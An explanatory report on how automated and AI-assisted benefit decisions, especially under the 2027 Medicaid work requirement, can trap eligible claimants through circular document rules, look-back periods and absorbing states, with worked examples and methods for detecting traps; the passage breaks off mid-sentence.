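# Training AI administrators to recognise decisions that trap people

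## AI in eligibility and enforcement decisions

Public agencies decide who receives health coverage, food assistance, unemployment pay and other benefits, and they penalise people who break the conditions. Software has done part of this work for decades. Agencies have recently begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for tasks that used to need a caseworker, such as reading a scanned payslip. An AI administrator is an AI system that makes, prepares or carries out eligibility or enforcement decisions for an agency, and a claimant is the person such a decision is about. Some decisions leave a claimant with no workable way to recover, even though each rule behind the decision looks sensible.

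A hypothetical case shows how an eligibility decision can trap someone. Ruth Keller cleans offices and has state health coverage on condition that she works a set number of hours a month. In April the agency asks her to prove her March hours with either payroll data or a letter from her employer. Keller worked the hours, but the cleaning firm never reported its wages to the state and went out of business on the last day of March, so the payroll database has no record of her work and nobody is left to sign a letter. Thirty days later the agency's software finds no proof on file and closes her case. Keller can appeal, but the hearing officer will consider only whether proof arrived by the deadline. She can also reapply once she has a month of payslips from a new job, but that takes until June, and her blood pressure tablets run out in May.

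### The life of a case

A benefit case begins when a claimant applies and states facts about income, household, health or work. The agency checks those facts against databases it can already access, then asks the claimant for any missing information, by document or interview. It then decides whether to approve the claim and for what amount. Approval lasts for a fixed period, and the agency checks the facts again at renewal. If they no longer support the benefit, or if the claimant has not responded, the agency closes the case. The claimant can then appeal, usually within a set number of days, or submit a new application.

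Keller's file ends in a procedural denial, which is a refusal or termination for an unfinished step, such as a missed interview, rather than for ineligibility. A case closed because the claimant was no longer poor enough to qualify can look much the same in a caseload total as one closed because a letter went to an old address, but only the first shows the programme working as intended.

An enforcement case starts when the agency finds that a claimant received too much money or broke a condition. The finding may come from a caseworker, an audit or a match between two databases. The agency then sends the claimant a notice stating the finding and the deadline for disputing it. If the finding stands, the agency sets a debt or a sanction, such as a fine or a suspended benefit. To collect, it withholds part of later payments, takes a tax refund or passes the debt to a collector. Eligibility and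 enforcement cases can lead to each other. Closing a case at renewal may prompt the agency to look for overpayments in earlier months, and collection can take the money a claimant needed to keep meeting the conditions.

### Coded rules, predictive scores and language-model agents

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments call AI into five classes, according to what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do. Three broader groups are enough for studying traps, because the relevant difference is how much of a claimant's future a system takes into account.

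Coded rules are the oldest way to automate these decisions. Programmers write the policy into software, which might approve a claim if income is below the limit and proof is on file. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN work this way, and caseworkers often review only a sample of the output before decisions become final. Rystrøm and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, note that these platforms typically failed because programmers had coded rules wrongly or in ways that distorted the policy. A coded rule tests only the claimant's current facts. It does not work out what the claimant will need to reopen a closed case, although that information is usually elsewhere in the same rulebook. A separate program could in principle assemble that information and compute the claimant's reachable set, meaning all the situations the claimant can get to from the present one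 by permitted and feasible actions.

A predictive score is a model's estimate, based on past cases, of how likely something is, such as a payment being wrong. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact and adds up the results, so auditors can read the weights. Other models are too complex for that, and auditors can only run cases through them and examine the results. Both kinds of model predict an outcome the agency cares about, using the records of other people in similar situations. A model might predict quite accurately that Keller will miss her deadline, but it would contain no information about why, what she could do about it, or what happens to her afterwards.

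Language-model agents are language models that can use tools to look up records, fill in forms and send letters over many steps. An agent could read a caseworker's note that the cleaning firm has closed, read the rule about employers' letters, and connect the two. It could then work out what Keller would need after a closure and whether she could get it. The two older kinds of system can do this only if somebody has modelled the path beforehand. It is unclear whether agents can do it reliably. Rystrøm and colleagues find that no current evaluation accurately captures agents' capacity for administrative tasks, and they warn that a model's explanation of its own output may not match the real basis for it. As a cautionary example, they cite MyCity, a New York City chatbot for business owners, built on outside models, that wrongly suggested employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

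A single case may pass through all three systems. A language model reads the payslip, a score marks the case for extra checks, and a coded rule closes it when the deadline passes. The system best placed to detect that Keller's employer no longer exists may then have no influence over the closure.

### The Medicaid work requirement

Many of the American examples concern Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which states run under federal rules. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes coverage for certain adults aged 19 to 64 conditional on work from January 1, 2027. The rule mainly covers adults who became eligible when states expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, people can comply by spending 80 hours a month on work, community service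 or a work programme, by studying at least half-time, by combining activities that add up to 80 hours, or by having a monthly income above a threshold. Some people are exempt, including those the law calls medically frail. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that about 18.5 million people could have to prove that they comply or are exempt. States must check compliance when people apply, looking back over at least one earlier month, and again at renewals at least every six months. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Indiana and New Hampshire will check every quarter.

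The start date has not changed, but on November 13, 2026, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period through June 30, 2027, in which they assess people against the rule but do not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. States have until December 11 to choose this option and must keep asking the questions and sending the notices in the meantime, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement*. The Center, a research group that wants the rule repealed, fears that many people will wrongly assume they are not eligible and not apply or renew. By November 20, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to take the option, according to *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026).

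Congress may repeal the Medicaid work requirements. *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months* (Nather and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and intend to seek further delay or abolition. It also notes that Nebraska's early start in May led to confusion and to refusals over missing paperwork. House Democrats are already demanding repeal in a government funding bill, according to *AOC, Sewell Lead Democrats Demanding Repeal of Medicaid Work Requirements* (Common Dreams, 2026). That article says more than five million people could lose coverage and gives the date as January 1, which does not account for the optional delay.

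### What states had begun to use by 2026

Money and workload both push states towards automation. A 2025 law will make Medicaid renewals more frequent and changes who pays for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. Most states whose payment error rate reaches 6 percent will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. That rate counts both underpayments and overpayments, but only for households that receive benefits. Wrongly shutting a household out does not raise a state's rate, so the rule gives states little incentive to choose software that avoids this mistake.

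Some of the new systems only give advice. States are rolling out chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. The advice is not binding, but a person who is told she does not qualify may never apply.

In most of the reported uses, AI does preparatory work. Between January and March 2026, Tolbert and colleagues surveyed the 43 states (counting the District of Columbia) that must apply the work requirement. Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma planned to use AI for it, and another 21 states had not decided. Five of the six meant to use AI to process documents and to improve data matching, four to support eligibility staff, and two to search medical claims for codes that point to frailty. In three states AI would deal with claimants directly, probably to help them find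 and upload documents. The states made these plans before the federal rules came out in June. Blake reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that analyses SNAP cases and flags possible problems. Axios reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

Examples of newer kinds of AI making final decisions are much harder to find. Florida comes closest, with lawmakers putting money in the 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) describes the plan as a review of recipients prompted by the new cost-sharing rule. As long as an official decides what to do with the results, the system is only helping to prepare the decision. Older algorithms have gone further. Arkansas used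 one to determine Medicaid home-care benefits, and thousands of residents lost hours of care. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

An AI that only helps prepare a case can still affect its outcome. Suppose a model flags a SNAP case, the agency asks for two more documents, and a coded rule closes the case when the claimant does not send them. The model did not close the case, but its flag led to the closure. People whom databases cover poorly are most at risk. State officials in focus groups told Tolbert and colleagues that data matching might settle the cases of 60 to 80 percent of current enrollees subject to the work requirement, and that they had little current information about the rest. They added that new applicants have no Medicaid claims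 on record, so a search of claims cannot show that an applicant is frail.

Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, health policy researchers at Stanford, propose limiting the damage by having AI extract facts from documents, approve clear cases automatically and send uncertain ones to staff (Stanford Health Policy, *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully*, 2026). They consider it riskier to let AI make judgements such as whether an illness "significantly impairs" someone's ability to work. (A federal court struck down that test for chronically ill people in October.) Automating approvals is safer than automating denials because an approved claimant gets the benefit, but a mistaken approval can be treated as an overpayment a year later, leaving the claimant in debt.

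Amanda Renteria, who heads the civic technology group Code for America, told Axios that states should try systems in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. That would catch a broken system but probably not Keller's problem, which affects only people whose employers have vanished and would barely change a county's figures.

### What counts as a trap

A claimant is trapped when they qualify for an outcome but have no workable way to get it. A way is workable if the law allows it, the claimant can use it, and it delivers the outcome in time without placing a greater burden on them than they can bear.

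The same exit must exist in the rules, be one the person can take, and come in time. Keller's rulebook contains a lawful exit, the employer's letter, but she cannot use it. She can make a new application, but that exit comes only after her tablets have run out. A checker that tested each condition separately would find one exit that exists and another that she can take, and might pass the case as sound.

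The words "the outcome they qualify for" also matter, because a refusal is a trap only if the person qualifies. Keller qualified because she worked her hours. If she hadn't, the refusal might be harsh, and people might reasonably oppose the policy behind it, but it would not be a trap in this sense. In an enforcement case, the outcome is what someone is due under the rules if they comply, such as the end of a suspension once they pay off the fine.

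The kinds of trap differ in the question they fail. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of trap | Question it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular requirement | Does a way out exist? | An identity card requires a birth certificate, and the birth certificate requires the identity card. |
| Absorbing state | Does a way out exist? | A ban has no end date and no procedure for lifting it. |
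| Near-absorbing state | Does it arrive in time? | Reinstatement is possible, after a four-year waiting list. |
| Benefit cliff | Is the cost bearable? | A raise of $50 a month ends a subsidy worth $300. |
| Excessive administrative burden | Can this person take it? | The only interview slots fall during the claimant's shifts, and the employer allows no calls. |
| Penalty that removes the means to comply | Can this person take it? | A suspended driving licence costs the claimant the job that would have paid the fine. |
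| Predictive model that never changes its answer | Does a way out exist? | A score depends only on past events, which no action can alter. |

The benefit cliff fits least well, because people don't qualify for a raise in the way they qualify for coverage. In this case, what they cannot get is a better income that an employer has offered them.

The three questions also require different information. The rulebook alone can often settle whether a way out exists, so that question is the easiest to automate. Whether a particular person can use the way out depends on facts that agencies often lack, such as whether a former employer can still be reached. Assessing time and cost requires knowing how long the way out takes and what the household can afford, and then deciding how much is too much, which officials and claimants will not always agree on.

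## Circular requirements

In a circular requirement, a person can get each item in a set only by already holding another item in the set. Someone who starts with none of them can never get any. This is true only if there is no other way to get any of the items. For example, if an identity card and a birth certificate require each other but the card office also accepts a passport, the two documents alone are not a circular requirement, because a person can use the passport instead of the birth certificate to get the card.

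Clerks may say "you need another document first" about different problems. A long chain of requirements can be exhausting, but it has a first step that the person can take. A contradiction is a set of rules that nobody can obey together. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statutory provision that the Utah Supreme Court called "entirely inoperable" for this reason in 1995. A single impossible requirement has no loop. For example, one man in Texas needed letters from three relatives to get his birth certificate, but he was not in touch with that many.

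These problems also need different remedies. A person facing a chain of requirements needs time and help. When requirements contradict each other, someone has to rule on which one prevails, and an impossible requirement has to be replaced with one the person can meet. A circular requirement can be fixed by giving the person a way to get one of the required items without already having the others, and it often doesn't matter which item.

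### The identity-document loop

In 2004 Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a birth certificate for a photo ID, and the state's vital records office required a photo ID for a birth certificate. *Photo Identification Barriers Faced by Homeless Persons* (Tompkins, 2004) documents both rules and a matching pair in Florida. A man in Fairfax, Virginia, lost his papers when his camp burned down, and each office sent him to the other. He collected copies from shelters where he had stayed, including one of his destroyed driving licence, but the DMV refused them. The paper's footnote on these rules cites only one requirement from each office, so the rules may have allowed other documents, such as a passport, though that would not have helped a man who had lost all his papers.

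Tompkins wrote for the National Law Center on Homelessness and Poverty, an advocacy group that had been hearing such stories from shelters and food pantries. The group surveyed 56 service providers, mostly by phone, in 15 states and Washington, D.C. Together the providers served 25,647 clients a year. They reported that 10.7 percent of clients lacked photo ID in a given month, and that 36 percent of clients could not get one because of the cost. They also reported that 53.1 percent were denied food stamps and 45.1 percent were denied medical services for lack of ID.

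These figures are weak evidence about the loop, mainly because the survey did not count people who needed each document to get the other. The figures also came from providers rather than from clients or agency records. The 53.1 percent cannot be a share of all clients, since only 10.7 percent lacked ID, and it is unclear whether everyone in that 10.7 percent had applied. The survey did not cover Virginia, where the Law Center separately contacted providers in three cities. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Without ID, Homeless Trapped in Vicious Cycle* still repeated several of the figures in 2017.

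Later research shows that people still run into this loop, but not how many are stuck in it. *You Need ID to Get ID* (Sanders, Burnett and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 North American studies and found five that described needing an address or existing ID to get more ID. In one of the five, nine of 102 people at identification clinics in Edmonton, Canada, said without prompting that "you need ID to get ID", or something close to it. *Eyeing ID* (Bonner, Fana and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 142 people in New Brunswick, recruited mainly through groups that work with people in poverty. Of those who answered, 39.4 percent had had difficulty getting or replacing a birth certificate and 47.7 percent a provincial photo ID. People who had trouble named cost more often than required documents, so a good part of that difficulty is probably not circular.

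### What Virginia and other places require now

Virginia has since removed its circular requirement. Under the Virginia Department of Health's *ID Requirements*, a person can order a birth certificate with either one "primary" document, such as a current photo ID, or two "secondary" ones. The secondary list includes a Medicaid card, a certified school transcript, a recent utility bill and a driving licence that expired no more than five years ago. The registrar can still refuse any application.

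Virginia DMV's *Getting a Virginia Driver's License or Identification (ID) Card* (2026) requires ID card applicants to provide proof of identity, legal presence and Social Security number, plus two proofs of Virginia residency. A birth certificate covers both identity and legal presence. An approved homeless shelter agreement now counts as one proof of residency, and a postmarked letter can be the other. In 2004, an Arlington shelter found that the DMV no longer accepted its letter unless the client also had two pieces of mail sent to the shelter, but many shelters did not accept mail for residents.

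Small differences between offices' rules can decide a case. The Health Department asks for a photocopy of the applicant's identification, while the Virginia DMV, which also issues birth certificates, accepts only originals. The Fairfax man might therefore get a birth certificate from the Health Department using the shelter's copy of the burned licence, but the DMV would not accept it.

A person's ability to get an ID can depend on where they were born as well as where they live. Robert Giddings, a homeless man in Flint, Michigan, had to get his birth certificate from Norfolk, Virginia, and Pew reports that he needed almost a year and a caseworker's help to obtain an ID. In Nashua Ink Link's *The ID dilemma*, a case manager in New Hampshire described a loop in which an ID requires a Social Security card and a birth certificate, a Social Security card requires a birth certificate, and a birth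 certificate requires an ID. Washington, D.C., has changed its procedure for birth certificates. The D.C. Department of Human Services' *No Fee Birth Certificate Program* describes kiosks that verify the identity of people born in the city, and vouchers that cover the fee for those who have been homeless. The voucher for an ID card still requires a birth certificate and a Social Security card.

### Computing which documents a person can get

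A short procedure can determine whether a particular claimant is stuck.

1. List every document that might matter, and for each one list every alternative route to it. A route is a complete set of things the person must hold at once.
2. Write down what the claimant holds today.
3. Add every document for which the claimant now holds everything on at least one route.
4. Repeat step 3 with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing.
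5. See whether the target document is in the set.

Let $S_0$ be the set of documents the person holds, and let $S_{k+1}$ be $S_k$ plus every document that has a route requiring only documents in $S_k$. The process must stop because the list is finite and every round but the last adds at least one document. If the target is missing from the final set, every route to it includes at least one item that is also missing. Tracing those items back shows the cause. If a trail ends at something this person has no way of getting, such as a letter from a third relative, the requirement is impossible for them. If every remaining trail leads back to a document already on it, the requirement is circular.

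Logicians have used this procedure, called forward chaining, for decades. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) applies it to deciding whether an AI search system has found enough facts to answer a question. A program needs only one counter per route to track how many items are still missing, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. The procedure can also identify what is missing. When Zhang deleted a needed fact from the searchable text, the system identified that fact in 87.6 percent of the cases that could be traced. Using the method on claimants' papers is a proposal, but the computation would be the same.

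Zhang proves that a simpler diagram, with an arrow from each document to whatever it helps obtain, loses essential information, because "a and b together yield c" and "either a or b yields c" produce the same arrows. Someone looking for circles on such a diagram would still find one in Virginia's current rules, since a photo ID helps to get a birth certificate and a birth certificate helps to get a photo ID. The diagram would not show that a person can get round this circle by using a transcript and a Medicaid card together.

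The hard part is writing the list of routes. Chaudhri and colleagues report that language models have become much better at extracting conditions and exceptions from legal text, though the researchers would keep the text itself as the authority. Once the list exists, an ordinary program should trace the chain of requirements. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) argues that a transformer, the design behind most language models, needs more layers as the chain gets longer if it must answer in a single pass. An AI administrator that can run code avoids that limit.

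### Three claimants in Virginia

Suppose three adults want a photo ID. All are citizens born in Virginia, and none has a passport. Each lives in a shelter that accepts mail and provides an approved agreement. Each also knows a Social Security number that the DMV can verify and can pay the $10 to $16 fee. The table applies the procedure to the strict loop of 2004 and to the 2026 lists.

| Claimant starts with | Strict loop, 2004 | Lists in 2026 |
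|---|---|---|
| No identity documents | Round 1 adds nothing; stuck | Photo ID in round 3, if a school and the Medicaid agency will replace their papers without ID |
| A birth certificate | Photo ID in round 1 | Photo ID in round 1 |
| A caseworker who can vouch | Round 1 adds nothing; stuck | The same as with no documents, because vouching does not prove identity |

The 2026 result for the claimant with no documents depends on offices outside the loop. If the school will send a certified transcript and the Medicaid agency will send a new card, round 1 adds both, round 2 adds the birth certificate and round 3 adds the photo ID. If the school asks for photo ID first, round 1 adds only the Medicaid card. One secondary document is not enough to get the birth certificate, so the procedure stops there unless the claimant can find another.

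The claimant with a birth certificate has no trouble under either set of rules, even though the 2004 rules were circular. A cycle in the rules traps only people who start outside it and have no other route in. It can help everyone else, since a person who loses one document can use the other to replace it. But people who lose both at once, through a fire, a theft or an eviction, can be trapped. Giddings's landlord threw out all his belongings, and a thief took the backpack of Jeffrey Tempest, the man in the New Hampshire story.

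An agency that searched its rulebook for cycles would flag many that harm almost nobody. If it tested the rules only on typical claimants, who already have a document or two, it would find no problem. The procedure has to start from the documents each claimant has. Checking each claimant's case this way is also much easier than proving that a whole rulebook traps nobody, which takes formal verification.

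### Attestation as a way out

The caseworker in the third row could get the claimant out of the loop if some office accepted her word about who the claimant is. Such a statement, called an attestation, breaks a loop because the person giving it does not need the claimant's documents. The federal food stamp rules that Tompkins cites allow this. When documents are not readily available, an employer, landlord, neighbour or social worker can confirm an applicant's identity in person or by phone, and the office cannot require any specific document. A claimant who cannot get a photo ID in Virginia could still prove identity for food stamps in one round.

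An attestation helps prove only the facts for which the office accepts it. Since July 2025, Virginia has let shelters, lawyers, school liaisons and some others certify that a person under 21 is homeless. According to the Virginia DMV, the certificate makes the ID card free, but the applicant must still bring the usual documents. An applicant who needs an ID to get those documents is therefore still stuck.

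Virginia accepts a state Offender Information Form from people who have been in custody. Both offices take it as a primary document for a birth certificate, and the DMV takes it as proof of identity for an ID card if it is less than 120 days old. This helps a person leaving prison with the form, but not a person whose tent burned down.

The argument against attestation is that it could enable fraud, because a false statement could produce a genuine card in someone else's name. States tightened their ID rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Virginia already limits who may certify homeless youth and reserves the right to check the signer's credentials, and a state could apply the same controls to statements about identity. Some cities already accept such statements. Pew reports that New York's municipal card accepts a letter from a homeless shelter as evidence of identity. Sanders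 and colleagues describe "ID banks", where a charity stores clients' documents and can vouch that a photocopy matches the one on file, but they found little research on how well these work. Bonner and colleagues, who also favour trusted verifiers, asked people for their opinions of ID banks but did not test one.

### Expiring documents

The procedure depends on documents staying usable once obtained. Tempest still had his birth certificate, so under the New Hampshire rules he could get a Social Security card and then an ID. He made five trips to the Social Security office over three months because staff disliked the certificate's condition. By then the shelter's money order for the fee had expired, and the shelter's letter proving his residency expired while he gathered more papers. He got the ID after five months.

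Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, deliberately make the same assumption, that nothing is ever lost, because it makes problems far easier. They call this ignoring delete lists. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) gives a guarantee that if no plan exists under this assumption, no real plan exists. But a plan can exist under the assumption when no real plan does, and *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) calls such a position an "unrecognized dead end". An agency can therefore trust the answer "unreachable" for a claimant, provided its list of routes is complete, but must check the answer "reachable" against a calendar.

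A program can record the dates on which each document is valid and search for a workable order in which to request them. Suppose a birth certificate takes ten weeks to arrive and a residency letter lasts 60 days. The claimant should ask for the letter last. If the birth certificate office also requires a residency letter, the claimant needs two, and a shelter that issues only one a year blocks the application. A document can also become less useful as it ages. In Virginia, a driving licence is enough by itself to order a birth certificate for up to a year after it expires. After that the claimant also needs a second document, and after five years the licence is not accepted.

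### Two agencies that wait for each other

Sometimes a claimant has every document but cannot proceed because two offices are each waiting for the other's decision, which computer scientists call a deadlock. For example, a housing office might refuse to confirm a tenancy until the benefits office approves rent support, while the benefits office refuses to approve the support until the tenancy is confirmed. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) cites a possibly apocryphal Kansas rule under which two trains meeting at a crossing must both stop, and neither may start until the other has gone.

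The same procedure finds a circular requirement between two agencies, as long as the list includes official decisions as well as documents. This list is harder to compile because someone has to combine both agencies' conditions, and each agency's file shows only that the case is pending, as it would during an ordinary delay.

One side of a circular requirement can end the wait by acting provisionally. Under Medicaid rules cited by Tompkins, for example, the state must help an applicant who lacks a Social Security number apply for one, and may not deny benefits while the number is being issued or verified.

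### Demands that the law does not make

Food stamp offices in Prince George's County, Maryland, wrongly told many homeless clients that they needed a photo ID to apply. Many of them gave up and never received the benefit. Running the procedure on the written rules would have identified a way for all of them to apply.

The remedy is to run the check twice, once on the rules as written and once on the rules as staff apply them. If the claimant can reach the target only under the written rules, the office should correct its practice rather than ask for another document. The list of rules as applied has to come from recorded refusals, complaints and caseworkers' experience, and it should include obstacles that no eligibility rule mentions. In 2004, for example, applicants for Supplemental Security Income, a federal disability and old-age benefit, did not need a photo ID to claim, but security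 guards required one before letting them into the building where they had to apply.

Past case files are a poor substitute for the written rules here. They would show people without ID failing to get food stamps, and an AI administrator trained on them could learn the unlawful ID requirement as policy.

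## Absorbing states and one-way rules

The procedure for tracing documents treats everything a claimant gains as permanent, but people can lose coverage and sometimes get it back. To follow these changes over time, an analyst needs a model in which claimants can both gain and lose coverage, and some changes are more likely than others.

### Situations, moves and closed sets

Mathematicians call a situation such as "enrolled" or "lapsed" a state. A transition probability is the chance that someone in one state this month will be in a particular state next month. For each starting state, these chances add up to 1, including the chance of staying in the same state. If they depend only on the present state, and not on how the person got there, the model is a Markov chain.

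In an absorbing state, the chance of staying there is 1. A closed set is a group of states that no move leads out of, so an absorbing state is a closed set with one member.

Larger closed sets are harder to notice. Suppose an office refuses every application from a man with no fixed address, and he applies again each month. He moves between "applying" and "refused" for as long as he keeps trying. Neither situation is absorbing, since he keeps leaving both, but together they form a closed set because neither leads to "enrolled". A program that searched only for situations nobody leaves would miss him, and his file would look active.

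Loops and dead ends are therefore the same problem, and one test finds both. The program lists every situation the man can reach. This reachable set is always closed, because anything he could get to from inside it is already on the list. If "enrolled" is not on the list, he cannot enrol, whether he is stuck in one situation or moving among several. Circular requirements fit the same description if a situation is defined as the set of papers a person holds, because someone who can add nothing to that set is in an absorbing state.

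This test needs only a list of possible moves. If a way back exists, the probabilities matter for estimating how many people will manage to use it.

### A monthly example

In a hypothetical programme, an enrolled person has a 0.05 chance of lapsing each month. A lapsed person has a 0.30 chance of returning, a 0.10 chance of giving up for good and a 0.60 chance of staying lapsed.

| This month | Enrolled next month | Lapsed next month | Given up next month |
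|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lapsed | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Given up | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $E$ be the expected number of months before an enrolled person gives up, and $L$ the same number for a lapsed person. One month passes whatever happens, and the person then faces the expected wait from the new situation:

$$E = 1 + 0.95E + 0.05L$$

$$L = 1 + 0.30E + 0.60L$$

Giving up adds no term because the wait from there is zero. The first equation simplifies to $E = L + 20$. Substituting that into the second gives $0.40L = 7 + 0.30L$, so $L = 70$ and $E = 90$.

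Suppose the agency makes returning harder, so the chance of return falls to 0.10 and the chance of staying lapsed rises to 0.80. The second equation becomes $L = 1 + 0.10E + 0.80L$, and the solutions fall to $L = 30$ and $E = 50$. The monthly chances of lapsing and of giving up once lapsed are unchanged, but the expected time to giving up is 40 months shorter.

The 40 lost months are all months of coverage. Under the first set of numbers, three in four lapses end in a return, so a person lapses four times on average before giving up, with 80 months enrolled and 10 lapsed. Under the second set, half of lapses end in a return, so the person lapses twice on average, with 40 months enrolled and 10 lapsed. An agency that measured only how long people spend lapsed before they give up would see no change.

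The 90-month figure is useful for comparing rules but is not a forecast. Everyone in this model eventually gives up, because giving up is the only permanent exit. Real claimants also leave by finding jobs with insurance, moving away or turning 65.

### Late papers and a different month

A one-way rule makes a state harder to return to than to leave. The Medicaid work requirement has such a rule in its look-back, the earlier period in which a person must have worked enough. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1*, the 2025 law, requires applicants to show that they complied in the month just before they apply, or in up to three consecutive months just before if their state chooses. Enrolled people must show one or more months of compliance, depending on the state, but these can fall anywhere since their last renewal.

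Suppose a woman has an even chance of working 80 hours in any month, and her state requires enrolled people to do so in at least one of the six months before renewal. If her months are independent, she has a 98 percent chance of passing at renewal. If she loses coverage and reapplies, her chance is 50 percent when the state checks only the previous month and 12.5 percent when she must have worked 80 hours in each of the previous three. On average, she would take two months to meet the first rule and 14 to meet the second. Real working hours tend to come in good and bad spells, which narrows the gap between renewing and reapplying. A state could also reverse the gap by requiring many months from enrolled people and only one from applicants.

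*Falling Through the Cracks*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), shows the effect with a hypothetical shop worker, Fatima. She works long hours in November and December, but her employer cuts them in January, when her renewal is due. She has reported a change of address, but the forms have already gone to her old home. In early February a pharmacy tells her she has no coverage, and she sends in the renewal paperwork at once. Her agency treats it as a new application and looks at January, when she worked too few hours. If the paperwork had arrived on time, her hours in either November or December would have been enough.

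CMS's federal regulation of June 2026, *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals*, confirms this account. It gives people a period after closure to send the missing information, but the date they send it becomes a new application date, and the applicant's look-back applies. Papers that miss the agency's deadline but arrive before the eligibility period ends still count towards the renewal. If Fatima's eligibility period ends on January 31, she can use any month since her last renewal if her papers arrive that day, but only January if they arrive on February 1.

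The regulation and the law also contain exits that CBPP's version leaves out. States must check their own data before asking for documents, so Fatima loses coverage only if those data miss her autumn hours. She could also comply through income. A fact sheet from CMS (2026) puts the threshold at $580 a month, which she would reach in January with 39 hours at $15 an hour. She might also have a case on appeal, because the 30 days to answer a notice of noncompliance start when she receives it, and it is presumed to arrive within five days unless she can show that it did not. However, some states may not have to send that notice if another fact, such as residence, is also unconfirmed, and a recent move could put her residence in doubt.

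If none of these exits works, Fatima has to wait until she works enough hours to qualify. If she works 80 hours in February, she can return in March under a one-month look-back. Under a three-month look-back, she needs 80 hours in each of February, March and April, and cannot return until May. In a state that adopts the optional grace period, which runs through June 2027, her February application could succeed even though she worked too few hours in January.

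An AI administrator could check for this problem before closing a case. It would test the claimant's record under the renewal rules and again under the rules that would apply the day after closure. If the record passes the first test and fails the second, a missed form will cause more than a short gap, so the agency has a reason to telephone the claimant before the period ends. This check is a proposal, but it requires no prediction because it only applies rules the agency must already have in its software.

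Early figures from Nebraska weakly support this. By August 2026, the state had refused 14 percent of new applicants over the work requirement and dropped 7 percent of renewing enrollees, according to the guide *Medicaid work requirement*. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the look-back may explain only part of the gap.

The regulation does soften another change of status. A parent of a child aged 13 or under is exempt from the work requirement. When the child turns 14, the state must count each month of full or partial exemption as a month of compliance, so the parent usually keeps coverage until the next renewal. A similar provision for late papers could credit people with the months that would have counted if they had renewed on time.

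### The month before admission

CBPP's second case concerns Gloria, who is out of work in February, has a car accident in March and applies for Medicaid from her hospital bed. States may excuse people from the work requirement for a month in which they receive hospital care. That exception applies to March, but eligibility for a March application depends on February. If Gloria applies again in April, her eligibility depends on March and she qualifies, but her coverage begins in April and does not pay for the March hospital stay. On CBPP's reading, asking for retroactive coverage would not help, because coverage for March would still depend on February.

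The regulation supports the main point and rules out another possible route into Medicaid. Hospitals can grant some patients temporary Medicaid based on what the patients tell them. CMS requires hospitals to apply the same look-back to these decisions, so the hospital would also have to ask Gloria about February.

She has a better chance of getting coverage if the accident has left her medically frail. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) explains that exclusions such as frailty depend on the month of application, while exceptions such as a hospital stay depend on the look-back month. The same injury could therefore qualify her in March under the frailty exclusion, but only in April under the hospital-stay exception. An AI administrator should check both before it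 prepares a refusal.

Gloria could not use the April route in Indiana, which has decided not to offer the hospital exception, according to INF2F's *CMS Releases New Guidance on Medicaid Work Requirements; Public Comment Period* (2026). She would have to recover and then complete a month of work or another approved activity before she could apply successfully, unless she qualified in some other way.

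Fatima's case is closer to a trap than Gloria's. Fatima qualified to renew, but a misdirected letter led to her facing a test she could not pass. Gloria did not qualify for coverage in March, so that refusal is a harsh result of the policy and not a trap in the strict sense. In a state with the exception, she qualifies from April, and the danger is that nobody tells her to apply again.

Timing matters even more for Daniel, the third person in CBPP's examples. He loses his job in June, looks for work and applies in August. The agency refuses him because job hunting generally does not count and he did nothing else in July. If he worked 80 hours in June before losing the job, he could have applied successfully in July in a state with a one-month look-back. Someone in his position who asked the agency for advice in early July would need to be told that this chance ends at the end of the month.

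### The bar on marketplace subsidies

People who cannot get Medicaid can often buy private insurance on an Affordable Care Act marketplace, with a tax credit that pays part of the premium. People eligible for Medicaid generally cannot get the credit, and the 2025 law extends that exclusion to people who fail the work requirement. For any month in which a person would have qualified for Medicaid "but for a failure to meet the requirement", the tax rules count that person as eligible for other coverage. CMS reads the provision the same way. In the model, the law blocks the move from "refused" to "subsidised private plan", which lawmakers may have intended.

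The bar has no fixed length. Because the wording applies month by month, it ends in either of two ways:

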